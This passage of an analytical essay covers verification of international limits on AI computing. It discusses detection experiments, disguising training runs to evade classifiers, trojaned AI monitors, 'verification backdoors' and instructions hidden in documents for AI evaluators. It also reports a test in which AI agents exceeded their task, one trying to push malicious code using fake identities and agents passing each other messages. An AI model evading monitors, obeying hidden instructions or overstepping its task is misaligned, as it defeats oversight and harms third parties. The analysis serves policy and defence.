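| Network taps | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware | No proven way to show from the traffic that only the declared workload ran |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running of jobs | Could fit existing chips | Verifiers need secure clusters and tamper-proof enclosures, and must predict how much power a job should use |
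| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The human layers are the closest to ready, but the technical ones would provide stronger evidence of compliance if they worked. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until research advances substantially. This is consistent with the Oxford report, in which Harack and colleagues allowed for five years of serious effort. In their report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart rely more on guards and inspectors in the meantime.

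The three reports mostly recommend the same tools. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, all of them include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, a register of chip locations and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. The reports by Baker and colleagues and by MIRI also include re-running declared jobs, but the Oxford report doesn't. The Oxford and MIRI reports include inspections of chip factories. Only the MIRI report would also follow money and track where AI researchers work.

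Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals give more attention to controlling known sites than to finding hidden ones or tracking new chips. They are fairly confident about controlling known sites, because inspectors who can't tell what a cluster is doing can have its power cut. This would stop a violation, but a cheating government would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors shut down its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such political questions out of their analysis.

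### Layers that fail together

Suppose each layer misses 20% of violations. If their misses are independent, two layers together miss 4%, and six miss about 0.006%.

Now suppose that half of each layer's misses have the same cause, so that 10% of all violations get past every layer. Two layers together then miss about 11% of violations and six miss about 10%, so the last four add almost nothing.

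Several layers of this scheme could fail for the same reason. At a hidden site, nobody is there to read the chips, network taps or power meters. A small, loyal team defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Verifiers would probably analyse both the network traffic and the power data on secure clusters, so a flaw in those clusters could spoil both analyses. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which may be fair for a big declared site with a large staff but is less convincing for a small hidden one.

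Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If each of six layers has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one is about 6%. False alarms make the agreement harder to sustain, as in the repeated dilemma. Verifiers could wait until two layers raise an alarm, which would cut the monthly chance of a false alarm to about 0.15% and still catch 99.8% of violations. These figures hold only if the layers' errors are independent.

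### What the 2026 experiments found

Several experiments in 2026 tried to recognise AI training from physical signals. Most of them tested classifiers that had learned from labelled examples, and all included attempts to disguise training as permitted work.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used telemetry, the measurements a chip reports about itself. They recorded nine of these measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual type of AI chip), ranging from a laptop GPU to the most advanced data-centre chips.

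In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads on a single NVIDIA H200 with a probe clamped around its power cables. The probe measured the current ten million times a second, in five-second recordings.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured the current into one H200, but built his monitor without any examples of training. He used only examples of permitted work, which meant idling or answering requests with one small model, and the monitor flagged everything else.

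Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power draw of a whole data centre. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second, and the power draw rises and falls with each cycle. The paper's software tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down.

| Experiment | Without concealment | With concealment |
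|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, with about 3% of other work flagged as training | 92.2% on average for methods new to the classifier, and 43% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on language models new to the classifier | At least 99% for three of four methods, and 48–88% for the other |
| Kimpson | 100% of training flagged, with 0.6% of text generation and 0.1% of idle time flagged by mistake | At least 99.9% for each of five methods |
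| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | At least 96% of five-minute windows, with 1% false alarms | As low as 27% of windows, but at least 87% of runs after a day |

(Gargiulo and Kulp give Rahman and Tajdari's average for new concealment methods as 98.2%, but that is their accuracy across all workloads.)

These are good results for such a young field, but they depend heavily on whether the defender has seen the method of concealment before. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which one side devised new ways to conceal training and the other retrained the classifier. After retraining, the classifier detected every method it had learned from. Before the last retraining, attackers who knew how it worked evaded it up to 94% of the time. A state that found a new method would keep it secret, so the figures for unfamiliar methods matter more. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their weakest result to at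 least 98% by adding a rule, but they designed the rule after seeing which method had evaded detection.

The operator's own software reads the counters, so it could also report false telemetry or replay old values. No classifier can solve this problem. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chip protects its readings from tampering. An external probe avoids this problem, but the verifier needs physical access to the chips and some way to guard the probe.

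A classifier that works in one laboratory may fail in another. Kimpson tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings, which came from the same model of chip. One flagged every window in which the chip was reading users' prompts, which is permitted work. The other made few such mistakes but missed one of three hidden training runs entirely.

Kimpson's own monitor learns from the same chips it will later watch, because the verifier first records permitted work on them. These recordings must cover all the permitted work. When he left some of it out of every recording, the monitor raised an alarm nearly the whole time that work was running, so the mistake was obvious. When the same work was missing only from the recordings the monitor learned from, but present in those used to set its alarm threshold, the threshold was set too high. The monitor then missed all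 188 hidden training episodes in his test. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so its output looked the same as that of a working monitor when the operator is complying.

Verifiers can test for this by openly running some training and checking whether the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged all of it, and the broken one flagged 0.17%. He warns that passing such a test doesn't prove that the monitor would catch a disguised run. Baseline recordings also go out of date. A monitor using a baseline recorded over a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

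### What the false alarms add up to

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of watching a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The monitored chip was also idle for most of those 8.8 hours. It generated text for only about half an hour, so the true rate during that work could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

At a 3% error rate on half-minute windows, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would falsely flag a chip that never trains anything almost 90 times a day. They point out that a regulator can move the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more training.

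Large training runs occupy many chips at once, so verifiers could ignore single alarms and respond only when hundreds of monitors go off together. This would remove nearly all the false alarms if they were independent of one another, but an operator that updated the software on every chip on the same night could change every chip's power draw and set off all the monitors.

A single meter for the whole site avoids much of this. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window means about three false alarms a day. They therefore combined each day's windows into one test, which raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. At that rate, verifiers who restarted the test daily at 1,000 sites would have one or two false alarms to investigate each day.

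In the day-long test, 13% of the runs hidden by the most effective method went undetected. Detection would have been practically certain if each of the day's 288 windows had an independent 27% chance of exposing the hidden run. But the chance of detection varied from run to run, so repeated checks could all miss the same one. 25 of the 200 runs left so faint a trace that the test would probably never have caught them, however long it lasted.

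Hiding a training run slows it down or requires more computing. In a small trial on one chip, the methods that hid the most from the site meter needed 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%. If a country needs almost twice the computing for a 30-day run, it must use almost twice as many chips or train for nearly 60 days, and both make discovery more likely.

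None of these groups measured a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues had no data from a working facility and devised their own model of how power varies when a site answers requests. The rhythm detector also can't distinguish training from permitted work that is rhythmic, or from other equipment at real sites that has a regular rhythm.

### How much computing a power meter can miss

A power meter might also show how much work a site did, whatever kind it was. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out the largest amount of hidden computing that a power reading can't rule out. The difficulty is that an operation doesn't have a fixed energy cost. It depends on how the chip is running, which the meter can't see. As a share of the site's capacity, the energy reading leaves room for hidden work of up to

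*h* × (*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>)/*r*<sub>hidden</sub> + *s*.

Here *h* is the share of capacity the declared work uses. A declared operation might use as little energy as *r*<sub>low</sub> or as much as *r*<sub>high</sub>, and a hidden operation might use as little as *r*<sub>hidden</sub>. The term *s* allows for uncertainty about cooling and idle power. Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so the true limit may be lower.

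Suppose the declared work takes up 60% of capacity, and each of its operations uses between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy. If a hidden operation uses at least 0.8 units and *s* is zero, the meter could miss hidden work equal to as much as 15% of capacity. If verifiers re-run the declared work and find that each operation uses between 0.98 and 1 unit, that maximum falls to 1.5%.

Measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips gave much worse figures for the meter alone. In the worst case, it could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip performs some kinds of operation faster than the declared kind. The assumptions behind that case may not all hold at once, but a schedule designed to cheat could hide at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% with the most additional information that Kimpson and colleagues considered, including re-running the declared work.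 Even this figure assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

Whether a hidden share of 5.9% is small enough depends on the ceiling. An H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the A100 result carried over, a site with 100,000 H100s would need more than five years to hide 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but only two days to hide 10<sup>24</sup>. With the power meter alone, the site could hide 41% of its operations and would reach 10<sup>27</sup> in about nine months. A power meter combined with re-running could therefore enforce a high ceiling, but not a low one, at a large site.

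### Smaller runs and hidden sites

The same contrast appears in the search for undeclared sites. The next table shows how long H100s would take to reach each ceiling, assuming they run at 40% of their top speed.

| Ceiling (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
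| 10<sup>27</sup> | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, image software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it, although the test included only four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

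Software that searched for the smaller sites would also raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary buildings, inspectors would have 10,000 false leads. Electricity records have a similar limitation, because millions of businesses use as much power as a 100-chip site.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of the scheme to fail. They estimate that outside observation can find sites down to roughly 10,000 chips if nobody is trying to hide them, and think a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out. These estimates rest largely on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better. But a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which is far smaller than outside observation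 can find.

Better algorithms make every proposed ceiling on computing harder to enforce. Suppose they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. The parties would have to lower the ceiling to keep covering that model, and they would then have far more sites to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Training methods that need less communication between chips also make monitoring harder, because a developer could spread one run over several small sites.

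Strict control of new chips would help against this. If every new chip goes to a declared site, a hidden cluster can't grow or replace failed chips, and inspectors mainly have to find chips hidden before the agreement began. The cluster's capability would then depend on how fast its chips age and how fast better algorithms get more out of each one.

Small runs also leave less time for discovery. If intelligence and whistleblowers together have a 20% chance of exposing a hidden project in any month, and the months are independent, a ten-month run has an 89% chance of being exposed, compared with 20% for a one-month run.

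### How much of Sacks's objection survives

Sacks is largely right about the present. Neither Baker and colleagues nor the Oxford report claims that a state could confidently verify limits on large-scale computing today. The 2026 experiments involved only single chips, small groups of chips or simulations, and no government has tried the methods on a rival's data centre.

His contrast with the Cold War is weaker. Limits on missiles also couldn't be verified until satellites improved before SALT I, so part of the solution was technical.

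The strength of his objection also depends on which promise he has in mind. Breaking a promise not to train models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take about 100,000 chips and most of a year. Such a project would be hard to hide from satellites, chip accounts and its own staff, and at a declared site it would also have to get past the sensors and random checks. For this kind of limit, "can't" looks too strong, especially if a few years of research go well. But 1,000 chips could break a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> in a month, and no published method comes close to finding a hidden site of that size reliably. His objection holds for that lower ceiling, and better algorithms may extend it to higher ones.

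China would also have to agree to this, and it would ask for the same in return. According to the Associated Press, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote before the September summit that substantive talks could begin only once the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies. American companies would have to let monitors that China trusts attach devices to their clusters, which Sacks may find harder to accept than the uncertainty about China.

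A pilot could settle some of the technical dispute before either side makes a promise. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teaming, in which people try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. Each government could offer one ordinary cluster, run a mix of permitted and disguised jobs on it, and let the other side's monitors try to tell them apart. Both would then have detection and false-alarm rates from a working data centre, which nobody has now.

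## Whether the parties can trust an AI monitor

If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest sites, 2,000 checks of such sites will produce about 100 false alarms. If half of the checks are in country A and half in country B, the two countries might tolerate 50 false alarms each. If A gets 10 and B gets 90, the monitor is just as accurate overall, but B has good reason to leave the agreement. B may also leave when the split is even, if A built the monitor and B has only A's assurance that the split will stay even.

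Distrust of this kind already hinders AI safety testing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) writes that from Beijing's perspective, evaluations based on closed American models can't be separated from the interests of the companies that own them. Washington is little reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider has checked. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants rivals to design the checks jointly and keep running them rather than issue a one-time certificate.

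### Errors on unfamiliar data

Developers measure a model's accuracy on particular data, and the figure may not hold on other data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to pick the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%. Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% on one dataset but 71% on another, which concerns safety. Part of the drop may come from pairs of answers that people would also disagree about.

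AI models also make mistakes about specialised national rules. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes tests in which even the best single model got almost one question in ten wrong. A treaty with its own definitions and declaration forms could easily be harder, because models will have been trained on so little text about it.

A model can also be right for the wrong reason. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass. A monitor that learned mostly from A's plants could mistake a harmless feature of B's plants for a sign of a breach, and B would face false alarms that nobody intended.

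### Records prepared to mislead

When a laboratory tests a model, the testers choose the questions, but under an agreement between rivals, the inspected party supplies many of the records and can tailor them to the monitor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* raises the same problem with grant applications, where applicants could hide instructions to the AI evaluator in the text. Such tailoring can be very effective, as it was against Rahman and Tajdari's classifier when the attackers knew how it worked.

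Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about monitors that screen the requests people send to an AI model. A serious violation would probably take many requests, and catching one could be enough. If a monitor catches only 5% of forbidden requests and a project needs 100 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4%. This assumes that the monitor's chance of catching each request is independent of the others, but a disguise that works once will probably work for most of the other 99.

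### Which country a model favours

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven pairs of small open models from American, French and Chinese developers. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat model, which the developer had trained further to answer users. The models read about incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names so that a preference for the defender or the country named first would cancel out.

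They measured bias in log-odds:

bias towards China = ln[P(model chooses China) / P(model chooses the other country)].

On a scale where zero is neutral, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 and the chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Further training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it, so six of the seven pairs moved in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. With only seven pairs, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided one time in eight, and Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China.

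Some models answered differently depending on the language of the question. The French model Mistral leaned against France in English and slightly towards it in French, but the English figure is unreliable because Mistral rarely gave one of the two permitted answers in English. Five of the seven chat models favoured China more when the text was in Chinese, but Qwen favoured it less, and the overall pattern could be chance.

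Simple remedies helped only partly. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its odds in China's favour fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first weakened Qwen's lean towards China but made Google's Gemma lean further against it. Hiding the countries' names may not be enough. Among invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) studied historical events that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China describe differently, and also found that simple instructions did little to reduce bias.

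In these experiments, the models judged who was in the right, while a monitor mostly has to answer questions of fact. Sympathy for one side is unlikely to affect a finding about whether an approval came before a launch, but it could affect a judgment about whether "ok, go" counted as approval. If Qwen's remaining 4-to-1 lean carried over to monitoring, it would put the probability of a Chinese breach at about 20% when the evidence justified 50%. The models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

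### Tampering by the builder

A developer could also deliberately build in a hidden bias. Reese and colleagues report on TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency announced in 2019 to study trojans in AI models. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone puts in a model, for instance by altering its training data. The model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. A's monitor could therefore pass every test in a pilot and later clear any file that contained the trigger.

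The programme's teams developed two main ways to find trojans. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This is fast and works best on small models when there are other models to compare them with, but in large models the oddities become too faint to detect. The other works backwards from the model's behaviour to the trigger. This was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, but it needs a lot of computing.

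Text makes the search especially hard. A sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10<sup>20</sup> possibilities, and trying a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years. Clever search methods don't have to try every sequence, but the trigger could also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and add that even after finding a trojan, defenders can't be sure of removing all of it. So if A trained the monitor, B can't settle its doubts by examining it, however much access A allows.

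### Agents that exceed their task

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had AI agents attempt a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it.

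This doesn't show that an AI inspector would favour one side or break out of a sealed machine. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules. No agent tried to break out of its test environment. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

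It does show that giving an agent a task doesn't ensure that it stays within that task. An AI inspector looking for a well-hidden breach would also have a hard task, and its host would worry about what it might try when it found a locked folder. AISI concluded that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to respect its limits. For sensitive sites, this favours an AI auditor that runs on a sealed machine and can give only a few permitted answers over an agent with a login to the plant's network.

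AISI is also introducing live monitoring, because its security team noticed the activity only through general checks on network traffic. But a host that could follow an inspector's every step live would learn what the inspector looks for, and could prepare its records accordingly for the next inspection.

### Building and testing a monitor together

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States and China expect to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Choosing and testing a monitor together would go much further, but rivals have done comparable things. The Open Skies Treaty lets a country inspect a foreign observation aircraft before takeoff to check that it carries only the agreed sensors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*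 (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) treats these inspections as a model for AI, and considers verification research better suited to rivals than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure. However, there is no single number both sides can measure to assess a language model's judgement, as there is for a camera's resolution.

Developing the monitor jointly should make both sides more willing to accept it, but it also lets either side insert what Bucknall and colleagues call a "verification backdoor", which that side could later use to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. That should work better for ordinary software, which people can read, than for the weights of a large model. The parties would also have to freeze the version they approved and repeat the tests for every update, while methods of evasion kept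 improving.

Open weights would let B run the monitor on its own computers and test it as often as it liked. But A could do the same, and could practice altering its records until they passed. For monitors that screen requests, Scher and Thiergart suggest hiding the monitor's workings from the country it watches. This makes evasion harder, but that country then has to run a rival's software without being able to read it. Open models may also be less accurate. The five small open models that Hossain and colleagues tested averaged 66% on the same questions where the three leading models averaged 92%, although larger open models would probably do better.

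Planted cases with known answers are the most direct test of error and bias, but the parties would need a lot of them. If a monitor catches all of 59 planted breaches, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of breaches like those. To show with the same confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, they need about 300 honest cases without an alarm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% false-alarm rate for country A and a 9% rate for country B, they need roughly 630 honest cases from each country. They could use fewer if they gave the monitor each case twice, with the countries' names swapped the second time.

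The planted breaches also have to be realistic, but a country's best examples might reveal what it knows about its rival's methods. Dong warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A trigger that only A knows will almost certainly not appear in B's test cases.

### Two monitors instead of one

If neither party trusts the other's monitor, each could use its own. The parties must then decide whether to raise an alarm when either monitor detects a breach or only when both do. Requiring both produces fewer false alarms than requiring one, but misses more breaches.

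The size of the effect depends on how often the monitors make the same mistake. If each is wrong with probability *e*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

*e*<sup>2</sup> + *ρe*(1 − *e*).

Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The table applies that figure to two monitors that each catch 95% of breaches and wrongly flag 5% of honest sites.

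| Rule | Breaches caught | Honest sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95% | 5% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 90% | 0.25% |
| Both must agree, correlation of 0.56 | 93% | 2.9% |
| Either may raise an alarm, independent errors | 99.75% | 9.75% |
| Either may raise an alarm, correlation of 0.56 | 97% | 7.1% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, a second check with independent errors left 2 or 3 false alarms. If the two checks' errors had a correlation of 0.56, about 29 would remain.

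Adding more monitors doesn't solve this. Hossain and colleagues calculate the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

The main group had ten judges, one for each pairing of five small models with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. In the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

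It is less clear how to find monitors that make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, which would favour using different suppliers. But Hossain and colleagues found that changing supplier made almost no difference among the leading models they tested. Using a different design may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for making decisions. Hossain and colleagues found a low correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open ones, but the small ones were much less accurate. They didn't test any leading Chinese models, so an American and a Chinese monitor might share fewer errors than the table assumes.

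Separate monitors also have to stay separate. In the AISI tests, one agent left public messages with instructions that later agents found and used.

The choice of rule also depends on the risk of tampering. If both monitors must agree to raise an alarm, A can protect itself with a monitor that always clears A, but if either is enough, B can use its own monitor to accuse A whenever it likes. Adding a third monitor from a neutral country and requiring two of the three to agree would limit both risks. If A's monitor always cleared A, the other two could still raise an alarm, and would catch 90% of breaches if their errors were independent. But A would have to show its secrets to a third system, and both sides would have to find a neutral country able to build it.

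With only two monitors, the parties could have people investigate when the monitors disagree. Neither side could then block an inquiry or convict its rival by itself.

### Human review of every accusation

A monitor may raise too many alarms for people to review. Kimpson's monitor would raise 1,100 false alarms an hour across 10,000 chips, and at ten minutes each, checking them would take more than 180 reviewers working around the clock. Reviewers also need to see the evidence, but the parties may have chosen an AI auditor so that no person would see it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a multinational committee could examine flagged material on computers with no outside connection, but they expect it to be hard to avoid leaking secrets.

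If A's monitor wrongly clears A's breaches, people who review only its accusations will miss them, so they would have to recheck some of the cleared sites too. If 5 of 995 cleared sites are in breach, a random recheck of 100 has only about a 41% chance of including at least one of them.

Some researchers consider human judgement essential to legitimacy. Annett and colleagues argue that enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention with AI would require sustained human oversight, systems that outsiders can audit, and cooperation among many states. An accused government seems unlikely to accept sanctions based on an AI's score if no person will defend it.

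The opposing worry is that review becomes a formality. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable. It warns that their blind spots also become harder to detect, which leads people to defer more to AI oversight. A reviewer who asked a second model to check the first would then often get the same mistake. The paper's measurements cover only models, and its claim that people will defer more is a prediction.

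Which side is right probably depends on whether reviewers can check the evidence without the monitor. In the AISI case, a human maintainer could read the malicious code and refuse it, though AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. An inspector can likewise see whether a photograph shows a fuel cask. But nobody can spot a hidden training run by looking at ten million current readings a second, so a reviewer would have to order another test, such as re-running the declared job. An agreement could require such independent evidence before one party accuses another on the basis of an alarm, but some breaches that only the monitor can detect would then go unchallenged.

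The parties can also test the reviewers by mixing accusations they know to be false in with the real ones. Reviewers who reject 45 out of 50 false accusations are checking the monitor's work. If they reject only 5, their approval of an accusation gives the accused government almost no evidence beyond the monitor's alarm.

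## From a suspected breach to a penalty

A monitor's alarm has no consequences for the accused party until others act on it. In most agreements between states, several bodies have to act in turn, and the accused can usually slow each of them down. Research on AI agreements has largely skipped these steps. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, recognise that an agreement needs an institution to resolve disputes and penalise violations, but analyse only the technical mechanisms.

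### Five places to stall

| Stage | What has to be settled | Who usually decides | How the accused can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Whether there is an innocent explanation | The parties, often in a joint commission | Refuse to meet, or make a counter-accusation |
| Fact-finding | What happened | Inspectors, once the host lets them in | Delay access and clean the site |
| Attribution | Who did it | Investigators with a mandate to name the culprit | Block or end the mandate |
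| Judgement | Whether it broke the agreement | A board or council of member states | Dispute the wording, or lobby members to abstain |
| Response | What the breach will cost | The UN Security Council, or each government separately | Find an ally with a veto |

The New START nuclear treaty left questions about compliance to a commission of American and Russian officials that decided by consensus. Russia stopped attending in October 2021, and Wasil and colleagues report that the United States did not formally declare a violation until January 2023.

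The Syrian case shows why attribution needs its own stage. Fact-finding missions from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could establish that chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint UN-OPCW team had the power to name those responsible until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. OPCW members then voted to give the OPCW itself that power, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote.

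In nuclear cases, inspectors report to the IAEA's board of 35 governments. The board can refer a state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that each UN member must apply at home. Iran's secret programme was exposed in August 2002, but the board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and the first UN sanctions followed in December 2006. This process took more than four years, while inspectors plan their visits to plutonium metal around the estimated 7–10 days needed to turn it into bomb components.

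### Thousands of methane alerts and few answers

The Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), run by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), shows how much alerts can achieve without penalties. It uses satellites to find large methane leaks, so far mostly at oil and gas sites, and notifies the government and the operator. Methane causes about a third of current global warming, and many of these leaks are cheap to fix.

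Some of the satellites split reflected sunlight into hundreds of narrow bands. A standard filter searches for the bands that methane absorbs, but some minerals and structures on the ground can look similar. In *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to distinguish these from methane, using 3,806 leaks that analysts outlined in images from one instrument and 5,965 places with no leak. The networks still raised many false alarms when they searched whole satellite images. Combining several networks produced over 74% fewer false alarms than an earlier model.

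In its first eleven months of operation, the software processed 25,024 scenes and helped analysts confirm 2,851 leaks, which led to 834 notifications. At least two analysts check each detection, and a third must agree before UNEP notifies anyone. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI flagged 80–85% of confirmed detections before an expert looked at them, and lets analysts process 12 to 15 times more data. (That percentage isn't a detection probability, because it leaves out leaks that both the software and the analysts missed.)

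The response has been much weaker. UNEP's *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024) counted 15 responses to 1,200 notifications, or about 1%. The share had risen to around 12% by October 2025, according to UN News' *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025). By June 2026, when UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries, it was still only 13% (UNEP, 2026). A response here means that someone investigated and sent information back, whether or not they made a repair.

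UNEP's November figures, reported in Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026), count 46 leak sources dealt with in 13 countries. UNEP had already notified operators and governments of more than 1,500 sources by the spring, so that is about 3% at most. The figures don't include a new worldwide response rate.

Some of the silence may have an innocent explanation. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports feedback on just over 170 sources, which linked most of the plumes to short, permitted releases such as planned work and emergency venting. In those cases the satellite had correctly detected methane, but nobody had broken a rule. Operators with a good explanation may also be the most likely to reply, so a smaller share of the other 1,300 or so sources could have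 one. Some repairs also take months or years.

Alerts have still led to some large repairs. A repair in Algeria stopped a leak that had lasted for decades and did as much near-term damage each year as half a million cars. Turkmenistan, long one of the worst sources of large leaks, has stopped eight of them. But it answered only about 20% of the 192 alerts it received in a year, according to National Herald's *Turkmenistan begins fixing methane mega-leaks after years of scrutiny & criticism*.

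Better detection would do little to increase the share of large leaks that get a response. If MARS finds 90% of large leaks and 13% of its alerts get a response, about 12% of large leaks get one. Perfect detection would raise that share to 13%. Meeting UNEP's target of an 80% response rate by 2030 would raise it to 72%, with detection still at 90%. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, the International Energy Agency's guide for governments, suggests that further measures may be needed to turn alerts into action.

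### Brazil sent police after its alerts

Brazil has used satellites to map new clearings in the Amazon once a year since 1988. In 2004 it added a much faster system, DETER, which compared frequent images of the same place and issued an alert where forest had disappeared. Its pixels were 250 metres wide, coarser than the 60-metre pixels of the main methane instrument in the Růžička study. But its alerts went to Ibama, the federal environmental police, who could fine offenders, ban them from using the land, and seize or destroy their equipment. Speed was important because Ibama could impose the costliest penalty, the loss of a tractor, only if it arrived before the tractor was moved.

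Police go where people are cutting down trees, so simply comparing places with more and fewer police could make policing look useless or even harmful. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, used cloud cover to get around this problem. DETER couldn't detect clearing through clouds, so a cloudier year brought fewer alerts and fewer police for reasons unrelated to how much forest people wanted to clear.

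The study covers 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016 and uses the number of deforestation fines as a measure of policing. It has two steps:

1. It estimates how much cloud cover reduced the number of fines. A typical increase in cloud (one standard deviation) reduced them by nearly 25% of the average.
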